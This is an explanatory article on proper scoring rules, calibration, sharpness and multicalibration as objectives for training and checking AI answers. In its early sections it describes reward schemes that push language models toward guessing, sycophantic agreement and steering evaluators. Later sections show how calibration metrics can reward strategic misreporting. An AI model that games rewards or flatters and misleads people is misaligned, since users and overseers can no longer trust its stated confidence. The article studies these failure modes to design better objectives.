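# Calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules as objectives for AI answers

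## What is a proper scoring rule, and what does it reward?

A scoring rule is a function that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain gets one score if it rains and another if it doesn't. The rule is *proper* if an answerer can get the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Such rules began as a way of checking weather forecasts. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the theory matured in the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. Scoring rules now matter for AI because the way developers score answers during training affects which answers AI systems learn to give.

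The purest case is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called this an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. A current version of the idea is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a machine that estimates the probability of an answer Y to any question X. Commercial chatbots do more than answer questions, but their developers face the same choice about what to reward.

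### Three things to reward

Most question-answering AI systems are language models, which are first trained to predict text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure assigns each response a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

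One option is to reward correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes the standard version, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A wild guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing always gets more reward on average. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as an answer the model had good grounds for.

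A model can also be rewarded for approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. But people may prefer to hear that they are right. If raters favour responses that affirm their views, the reward model learns that preference, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. Further training can then make the language model agree more, even with false premises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally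 that RLHF rewards a response for its effect on the evaluator, which creates pressure towards responses that steer people instead of informing them.

The remaining option is to have the AI state a probability and score it against the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that proper scoring rules could serve as the objective for an oracle AI, although the standard theory assumes that the answer does not influence the outcome. Whether this works depends first on the choice of rule, because some natural-looking rules reward exaggeration.

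### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who knows the scoring system may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. To prevent this, Brier proposed asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them by their squared errors.

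For a yes/no question, let q be the stated probability of yes, and let a be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The Brier score is

(q − a)²

and lower is better. Now suppose the answerer's real belief is p. With probability p the answer is yes and the loss is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p the answer is no and the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

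The last term, p(1 − p), does not depend on q, so the answerer cannot change it. The other term is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the believed probability p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose an answerer is 70% sure that the answer is yes, and the penalty is the squared error. Stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 1 gives no penalty in the seven cases out of ten where the answer is yes and a penalty of 1 in the other three, for an average of 0.30. Stating 1 therefore scores better on most questions but worse on average, so the rule rewards honesty only in expectation.

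This result depends on squaring the error. If the loss is instead the absolute error, |q − a|, the expected loss at a belief of 0.7 is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls steadily as q rises, so the best statement is q = 1. An answerer who is 51% sure should likewise claim certainty, and one who is 49% sure should claim certainty of the opposite. Up to sign and a constant, absolute error is the same as a score equal to the probability the answerer gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this linear score for continuous quantities and warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

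The table gives the expected loss for an answerer whose real belief is 0.7. The last column uses the log score, the other widely used rule.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Absolute error | Log score (as a loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Older papers sometimes report Brier scores on a different scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

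### The log score, and what the choice of score changes

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. As a loss, it is −log q when the answer is yes and −log(1 − q) when the answer is no, which machine learning researchers call cross-entropy. It too is strictly proper: the expected loss, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is smallest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p.

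Under both scores, answerers minimize their expected loss by stating the probability they actually believe. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize dishonesty and error, and they differ most on confident mistakes. An answerer who states 0.99 and is wrong loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score (with natural logarithms). At 0.999, the Brier loss is still just under 1, but the log loss is 6.9. Each further nine adds another 2.3 to the log loss, which is infinite for a wrong answer stated with certainty, whereas the Brier loss never exceeds 1.

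Whether the Brier score or the log score is better depends on what the probabilities are for. Gneiting and Raftery present a result, due to Mark Schervish, that connects proper scores to decisions. Suppose many users each have a yes/no decision to make and a probability threshold at which they switch from one action to the other. For example, someone who hates getting wet might take an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain, while someone who hates carrying things waits for 80%. Under mild conditions, a proper score amounts to a weighted sum of all these users' losses. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The log score is therefore sensitive to the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which may matter for a question about the safety of a drug, while the Brier score barely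 registers it. But this sensitivity also lets a few confident errors, or a few mistakes in the answer key, dominate a log score averaged over thousands of questions.

Language models also train on the log score because it is practical to compute. When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute a Brier score over all of them, whereas the log score needs only the probability of the passage someone wrote. Shao and colleagues instead applied the Brier score to one token at a time, and found that this could improve a model's translations and summaries.

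A base model is therefore trained on a strictly proper score, but the outcome being scored is the next piece of text, not whether that text is true. A model that accurately predicts what people write about a medical myth may give the myth high probability. The Scientist AI design tries to address this by labelling its data so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are separate statements, each with its own probability.

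### Where proper scores come from

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family, and one theorem describes all of it: every proper score comes from a convex function, meaning a curve that bends upward or runs straight but never bends downward. John McCarthy stated a version in 1956 and Leonard Savage gave a better-known one in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later proved it in a general form. For yes/no questions, and with scores written as rewards (higher is better), it reads

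S(q, yes) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, no) = G(q) − qG′(q),

where G is the convex function and G′ is its slope. The reason it works is geometric. An answerer who believes p and states q expects G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height, at the point p, of the straight line touching the curve at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, so this height is at most G(p), and stating q = p attains it. Choosing G(q) = −q(1 − q) gives back the Brier score with its sign reversed. Choosing G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) gives the log score.

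If the curve has straight stretches, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because all the statements along a stretch share one tangent line and earn the same score. One example is a rule that gives the answerer a point whenever the side it called more likely turns out to be right, so that a statement of 51% earns the same as one of 99%. The answerer can't raise its expected score by misstating its probability, but it also loses nothing if the stated probability is on the same side of 50% as the one it believes.

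It is also easy to make a proper score improper by accident. Adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive number keeps it proper. But meteorologists often report "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. This divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, at least, the gain from hedging approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

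### Probabilities for settled facts

Unlike whether it will rain tomorrow, many questions people ask an AI already have fixed answers, such as whether a long number is prime or in which year a treaty took effect. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once a model has written its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain, and the stated probability expresses that uncertainty.

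Computational uncertainty is the less familiar of the two kinds. A number itself determines whether it is prime, but someone who has not done the arithmetic may still reasonably put the probability at 5%. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence than a direct guess from the axioms, even though the sketch adds no information about the world. Two answerers with the same data can therefore honestly state different probabilities for the same settled fact. The score is calculated the same way in either case, because it depends only on a belief and an outcome.

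It does need a belief, though, which raises the question of what a belief is in a machine. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the AI has explicit beliefs, so a report is honest if it matches them. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its outputs depend on its prior, its data and the kind of model it is, but not on the effects of its answers. In both usages, an honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because its data are poor.

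Proper scores still reward finding out more. Suppose an answerer says 70% on a large batch of questions, but with more thought could split them into one half where the right probability is 90% and another where it is 50%. Its average Brier loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. McCarthy had this incentive in mind from the start. In a letter about the 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) described the problem of paying a weatherman so that he reports his actual subjective probabilities and runs the experiments his employer would choose to run if the employer bore their cost. The solution turned out to be equivalent to selling the weatherman the business and making a fair side bet with him on the weather.

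### Calibration and sharpness

A scoring rule gives each answer its own number, while calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies across many answers. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right. One wrong answer given at 70% doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated. If 690 of a thousand such answers are right, its calibration looks very good, and if only 450 are right, it is badly overconfident. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way, grouping them by stated probability and comparing each group with how often it rained. The stated probabilities were related to the frequency of rain, but the forecaster's scale needed adjusting.

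Sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are. On yes/no questions, it is lowest when a model always answers 50% and highest when it only answers 0% or 100%. Sharpness alone doesn't make forecasts good, because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) judges forecasters by the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. An average proper score reflects both calibration and sharpness, and one can separate their contributions.

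## Why is calibration alone not enough?

An answerer can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions if it always states the base rate, which is the overall share of yes answers. For example, if half of the questions in a set have the answer yes, it can say 50% every time. Proper scores distinguish this answerer from a knowledgeable one, and an identity that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how.

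### Splitting the Brier score

Put all the answers that share a stated probability into one group. Suppose the answerer stated P in a group, and a fraction f of the answers there turned out to be yes. The algebra that gave the expected Brier loss in the previous section works here too, with the frequency f in place of the belief p. The average squared error in the group is

(P − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The second measures how mixed the group is, from 0 if every answer in the group is the same to 0.25 if they are split evenly. The average of the first term over all the answers is the calibration error. The average of the second is called refinement, and lower is better.

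Murphy split refinement further. If all the questions were in one group, the second term would be b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. This is the outcome uncertainty, and the answerer can't change it. Sorting the questions into groups with different frequencies lowers the total by exactly the average of (f − b)², which is the resolution. So

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

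Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains these terms by replacing every stated probability with the actual frequency in its group. The calibration error is the resulting improvement in the Brier score, and the resolution is the corrected answers' remaining advantage over the base rate.

Suppose three answerers give probabilities of yes for the same set of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes. The base-rate answerer always says 0.5. The informed answerer sorts the questions into two equal groups and says 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the answer is in fact yes for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The overconfident answerer sorts the questions in the same way but says 1 and 0.

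| Answerer | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score | Log score (as a loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | infinite |

The informed and overconfident answerers have the same knowledge, and overconfidence worsens the Brier score by only 0.01. The overconfident answerer is miscalibrated but easily beats the calibrated one that always says 0.5. In general, a forecast has a better Brier score than always giving the base rate when its resolution exceeds its calibration error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls such a forecast "useful".

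The log score reverses this ranking because a tenth of the overconfident answerer's certain claims are wrong. Even if it said 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 1 and 0, its log loss would be 0.692, almost the same as the base-rate answerer's 0.693. At 0.9999 and 0.0001, its log loss would be 0.92. The rankings differ because the log score gives heavy weight to extreme thresholds. A user is better off with the overconfident answerer if their threshold for acting is between 10% and 90%, but better off with the base-rate answerer if it is more extreme.

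Some miscalibrated predictors are better for everyone than always forecasting the base rate. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a rain predictor that correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days it predicts 49% when the true frequency of rain is 51%, or the reverse. Whatever decision they face, no user does worse with this predictor than with a calibrated forecast of 50% every day.

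### Sharpness, resolution and refinement

Sharpness depends only on the probabilities the answerer states, while resolution also depends on the outcomes. The overconfident answerer is sharper than the informed one, but its resolution is the same. An answerer that chooses its answers by coin flip and claims certainty is as sharp as possible, yet its resolution is zero and its calibration error is 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.50, twice the base-rate answerer's.

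If an answerer is perfectly calibrated, the stated probability equals the observed frequency in every group of answers with the same stated probability. The spread of its stated probabilities around the base rate therefore equals its resolution. Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration makes sense because, once the probabilities are calibrated, extra sharpness has to come from knowledge.

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a number to show why sharpness matters as well as calibration. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of the simulated weather, a second always issued the long-run distribution, and two more made systematic errors. All four appeared to pass the standard calibration check at the time, which tested whether outcomes fell evenly across the forecast distributions. A measure of sharpness separated the first two, because the long-run distribution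 had twice the variance of the ideal forecasts.

The terms are not standard. Some authors use "sharpness" to mean resolution, while *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses it to mean what we call refinement here.

"Refinement" also has an older use, comparing forecasters without choosing a score. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg called one forecaster *sufficient* for another if it could add randomness to its own forecasts to produce ones with the same statistical properties as the other's. If both are calibrated, the first is at least as refined as the second. For example, the informed answerer could imitate a calibrated answerer that says 0.7 and 0.3 by swapping its two labels at random on a quarter of the questions. That answerer couldn't imitate the informed one in this way, because randomness can't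 add knowledge.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that Murphy's split exists for every strictly proper score, including the log score, and that a forecaster who is sufficient for another always has at least as much resolution. All proper scores therefore agree when one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, but they can disagree when neither forecaster is more refined than the other. For example, a fourth answerer that knows the answers to 60% of our questions for certain and says 0.5 on the rest is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.10, slightly worse than the informed answerer's 0.09, but its log loss is 0.28, which is better than the informed answerer's 0.33.

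Such reversals also occur between bounded scores. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) give two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that rank differently on refinement under the Brier score and another bounded proper score. Calibration is more robust to the choice of score. They prove that if calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it goes to zero under every bounded proper score.

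### Measuring calibration error

The most common measure of calibration in machine learning, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the absolute gap |P − f| in each group, averaged over all the answers. In the table above, the ECE is 0 for the first two answerers and 0.1 for the overconfident one.

A weakness of ECE is that it can change greatly when the answers barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common statements, one true and one false. A predictor that says 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0. If it instead says 0.51 for the true one and 0.49 for the false one, each statement forms its own group, with a frequency of 1 or 0, and the ECE jumps to 0.49. Yet the predictor has become slightly more informative, and its Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.24.

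In practice, models state so many different probabilities that researchers group similar ones into bins, and the measured calibration error depends on the bins they choose. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.49 to statements that are all false and 0.51 to an equal number that are all true. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and the error is 0.49. With five, both groups fall into the same bin and the error is 0. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in image classifiers of one design trained on different subsets of the data. Changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between the usual binned error and the classifiers' quality.

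The smooth calibration error avoids the jumps. Both it and the ECE can be defined by giving each stated probability v a weight w(v) between −1 and 1, then averaging w(v)(a − v) over all the answers, where a is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. In the example, the weights that produce it are +1 at 0.51 and −1 at 0.49. The smooth calibration error is the largest average when w may not change faster than v does, so the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02. This reduces the error from 0.49 to 0.0049.

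Gopalan and Hu prove that moving the predictions by an average distance d changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2d. Researchers also use smooth calibration error to connect calibration with training loss. But a model that always predicts the base rate still has zero error, as it must under any measure of calibration alone.

### Calibrated forecasts without any knowledge

The base-rate answerer has to know the base rate, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing even that. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses as the forecasts come in.

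The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise an adversary could work out the next forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry the rest of the time. Every group of days with the same forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. A randomizing forecaster avoids this because the adversary knows the odds of each forecast but has to choose the weather before seeing which one is drawn.

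A simple procedure of this kind forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. For each step, it tallies how many more days it has rained than the forecasts at that step implied. If any tally is zero, the forecaster uses that step. If none is, the tally at 0% must be positive and the tally at 100% must be negative, because the share of rainy days can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. So there must be two neighbouring steps where the lower tally is positive and the upper one is negative.

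Suppose these are 40%, where it has rained three days too many, and 50%, where it has rained three days too few. The forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between them. If it rains, either the 40% tally moves 0.6 further from zero or the 50% tally moves 0.5 closer. If it stays dry, either the 40% tally moves 0.4 closer or the 50% tally moves 0.5 further away. The expected movements toward and away from zero almost cancel, whatever the adversary does. The remainder is due to the gap between the steps, and a finer grid makes it as small as desired. When the two tallies differ in size, the forecaster adjusts the coin's odds to compensate.

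This forecaster uses only its own record, so passing a calibration test is not evidence of expertise. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that experts should be tested by the Brier score, because no procedure can guarantee a low refinement score. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, every forecaster's Brier score will be about 0.25 or worse in the long run. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who spots the pattern can score 0, while a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day still scores 0.25.

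Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day is miscalibrated but separates the two kinds of day perfectly. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. They prove that, for any forecaster and any weather, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration error. Relabelling cannot add resolution, because resolution depends on how well the original forecasts tell the days apart.

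### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Calibration gives no credit for knowledge, and on a finite set of questions, common calibration measures can also penalize an answerer for stating what it knows. A measure is called *truthful* if an answerer that knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examined this property systematically in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* and found that the existing calibration measures were far from truthful. Proper scores are truthful by definition, but they don't fall to zero for calibrated forecasts, so they aren't measures of calibration.

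In one example, a block of three events repeats: a fair coin flip, something that never happens, and something that always happens. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin usually won't come up heads exactly half the time, so the honest forecaster's measured calibration error is usually above zero. A strategic forecaster can cancel this chance error. If the coin lands heads, it says 0.5 for the impossible event; if the coin lands tails, it says 0.5 for the certain one. Exactly half of the events it gives 0.5 then occur, and its calibration error is zero. Under the Brier score, which is proper, this lie doubles the average loss from 0.083 to 0.167.

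Misreporting can help even if the answerer gives all its answers before seeing any outcome. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider questions whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest answerer states a different number each time, so every group contains a single question and the ECE is at least 1/3. If the answerer always says 0.5, the ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Binning reduces the gap but doesn't close it. Hartline and colleagues prove that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, including the smooth calibration error, replacing every answer with the average answer doesn't worsen the result on any sample. A developer who picks models by their measured calibration error may therefore favour models that give vaguer answers.

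The cause is sampling noise. Each group's frequency differs from the true probability by chance, and an answerer with fewer groups averages more of this noise away. Hartline and colleagues designed a measure whose noise doesn't depend on the grouping. It picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and splits the answers into those below it and those above. It then adds up the differences between statement and outcome on each side, squares the two totals, adds the squares, and divides by T², where T is the number of questions. The result is averaged over all thresholds. Because variances of independent outcomes add, the expected result is

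(the same measure applied to the true probabilities instead of the outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for an honest answerer. The second depends only on the true probabilities p, so misreporting can't lower it. Honest reporting therefore minimizes their sum. This isn't true of the usual squared version of binned ECE, because it divides each group's squared total by the group's size, which gives more weight to noise in small groups.

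Language models often give one answer with a confidence, and they can also improve a calibration score by choosing a worse answer. Lu and colleagues show that a truthful yes/no measure stops being truthful when applied to the confidence in a chosen answer, because the model also chooses the answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and the best one has a 50% chance of being right. Choosing it contributes noise of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Choosing an option with a 10% chance, and reporting 10% confidence, contributes only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding a small penalty for wrong answers.

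In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be perfectly truthful if it goes to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. The difficulty comes from rare bad luck. If a hundred fair coin flips all land tails and are followed by a hundred events that are certain to happen, an honest forecaster looks badly miscalibrated at 0.5, but it would look perfectly calibrated if it kept saying 0.5 for the certain events. Such histories are so improbable that the incentive to lie can be tiny. Haghtalab and colleagues had already limited the gain from lying to a constant factor by computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events, so that a forecaster can't tell which past errors it needs to cancel. Gokul and colleagues make the possible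 relative gain shrink almost exponentially with the number of events by ignoring errors small enough to be chance and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

### Which to optimize and which to check

Even a perfectly truthful calibration measure makes a poor training objective, because the base-rate answerer is calibrated and its error must also approach zero as the sample grows. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, Hartline and colleagues' measure gives the base-rate answerer in the table an expected error of 0.00025 and the informed one 0.00009. Lu and colleagues prove that the more informative of two calibrated answerers always does better on this measure. But the gap shrinks as the sample grows, while the Brier score separates the two by 0.16 at any sample size. The overconfident answerer's error is about 0.005, twenty times that of the base-rate answerer. Training on this measure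 would therefore mostly teach a model to avoid false precision, which it could do by always saying 50%.

A proper score rewards both knowledge and honest probabilities, but its average doesn't show which is missing. A Brier score of 0.21 could come from a calibrated answerer that always says 70% or 30%. It could also come from one that always says 100% or 0% and is wrong on 21% of the questions. The first needs better information or harder thinking to improve. The second could lower its score to 0.17 immediately by saying 79% instead of 100% and 21% instead of 0%, if both kinds of answer are wrong equally often. A calibration measure such as ECE distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for the first and 0.21 for the second. Calibration measures are therefore useful for diagnosing a model trained on a proper score, although an average over all questions can still hide calibration errors within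 particular groups of them.

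## Which standards are stronger than calibration on average?

Suppose an AI answers equal numbers of medical and legal questions and states a confidence of 0.7 every time. It is right on 90% of the medical questions and 50% of the legal ones. Overall, 70% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its stated confidence is much too low for someone who asks only medical questions and much too high for someone who asks only legal ones.

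### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

One stronger standard is calibration within each group of questions as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) called this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a bank might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the bank's predictions are calibrated, but creditworthy people in the community can't get loans.

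A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within every group, the frequency of yes outcomes among questions given probability v is close to v, for every v the predictor states. The original definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some stated probabilities occur too rarely to check. The groups can overlap. For example, a question about medical negligence belongs to both medicine and law, and the predictor has to be calibrated on each group.

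Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it only requires the average stated probability in each group to match the frequency of correct answers in that group. Suppose an AI states a probability of 1 on half of the medical questions and 0.8 on the other half, but is right on 90% of each half. Its average stated probability is 0.9, so it is multiaccurate for medicine, but it isn't multicalibrated. The AI that always says 0.7 fails both standards.

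### The correction algorithm

If a developer has a set of questions with known outcomes, they can correct an existing predictor without retraining it. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a simple version of the procedure:

1. Round the stated probabilities to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each group and each stated probability, measure the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Pick the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the combination's share of all questions, is largest.
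3. Shift the predictions there by the gap, and round again.
4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is within a chosen tolerance.

For the AI that always says 0.7, two corrections are enough. One raises its confidence in medical answers to 0.9, and the other lowers its confidence in legal answers to 0.5.

The procedure has to stop because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't go below 0. Shifting predictions to the actual frequency removes their calibration error, a term in Murphy's decomposition, so the Brier score over all questions falls by the squared gap times the share of questions corrected. In the example, each correction lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Since the score starts at 1 or less, at most 1,000 corrections can each lower it by 0.001 or more. Rounding undoes a little of the improvement. Detommaso and colleagues allow for this in their bound of fewer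 than 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerance for the product of a group's average squared gap and its share of the questions.

This argument is needed because the groups overlap. Raising the predictions for medicine also raises them for medical negligence, which may make the legal group less calibrated. The algorithm may have to correct the same group several times, but it can't return to an earlier set of predictions if every correction lowers the Brier score.

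Multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any predictor has a multicalibrated counterpart whose squared error is at most slightly larger. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the corrections make the model more complex because they add new parts to it.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, started from a different problem, what a probability means for an event that happens only once. They treat the predictor as a simulator. If it gives a case a probability of 0.7, it draws an artificial outcome that is yes with probability 0.7. A tester then receives the case with either its real outcome or an artificial one, and accepts or rejects it. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of testers if every tester in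 the class accepts real and artificial outcomes at nearly the same rate.

The AI that always gives a probability of 0.7 fails a test of this kind. A tester that accepts whenever the question is medical and the answer is right accepts 45% of the real cases but only 35% of the artificial ones. The difference of 0.1 is the share of questions that are medical, 0.5, times the gap between the stated probability and the frequency of right answers among them, 0.2. Any group can be turned into a tester in this way, and any tester can be turned back into groups, so passing such tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

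Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which differ in how much the tester can see of the predictor.

| Level | What the tester sees, besides the case and an outcome | Equivalent standard |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The stated probability for that case | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | The predictor's answers on any cases the tester chooses | None (stronger) |
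| Code access | The predictor's full code | None (stronger) |

At the second level, a tester can check a group and a stated probability together, as multicalibration requires. For example, it can accept only when the question is medical, the answer is right and the stated probability is 0.9.

The two upper levels require much larger predictors. For the lower two, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough however complicated the real world is, where s is the size of the testers and ε is the permitted difference in acceptance rates. With oracle access, the size of the predictor they construct grows exponentially in 1/ε². They show that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable if a well-studied problem about counting patterns in graphs is as hard as computer scientists believe. This is because a tester can use the predictor's answers to easy questions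 to check its answers to harder ones, which the tester couldn't have solved alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction algorithms, such as those used by courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm, not just see its past predictions.

A predictor can pass every test in a class without its probabilities being true. Suppose half of all cases are certain to turn out yes and the other half no, but no efficient computation can tell them apart. A predictor that always assigns 0.5 then passes every efficient test, even though each of its probabilities is off by 0.5. Passing every efficient test seems a reasonable standard for questions with settled answers, where the uncertainty comes from limited information or computation.

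### What the stronger standards rule out

An answerer that always states the overall base rate fails both multiaccuracy and multicalibration if any group's rate differs from it by more than the tolerance. A multicalibrated answerer is calibrated within each group, so its Brier score there can't be worse than that of always stating the group's own rate. In our example, its score is at most 0.09 on medical questions and 0.25 on legal ones.

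An AI can be multicalibrated while stating only its average accuracy on each group. If it is right on 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones, it can state 0.9 on every medical question and 0.5 on every legal one and be perfectly multicalibrated for the two groups, though it gives no indication of which legal answers are wrong. If the two rates were equal, it could state the same confidence for every answer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that multicalibration can permit very coarse predictions, and that only some collections of groups force finer distinctions. If every question is its own group, only the true probabilities satisfy multicalibration. With suitable groups, multicalibration also produces omnipredictors, which support good decisions under many different loss functions.

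### Group-wise calibration of language models

Detommaso and colleagues applied these methods to four language models on six question-answering datasets. For each answer, they asked a model whether the answer was correct and used the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" as the initial confidence. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by having a model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics.

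Ordinary calibration, a simple rescaling of confidence that ignored the groups, achieved most of the improvement on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. It lowered the average Brier score from 0.305 to 0.228. The algorithm described above only reached 0.252, because it overfitted by correcting chance errors in small sets of questions. A modified version, which corrected larger sets at a time and stopped when the score on separate validation questions no longer improved, reached 0.225. It was also better calibrated than the rescaled confidence in all 16 subject areas tested, but usually by a small margin. In law, for example, the average squared gap was 0.126 before correction, 0.0096 after rescaling and 0.0085 with the modified algorithm.

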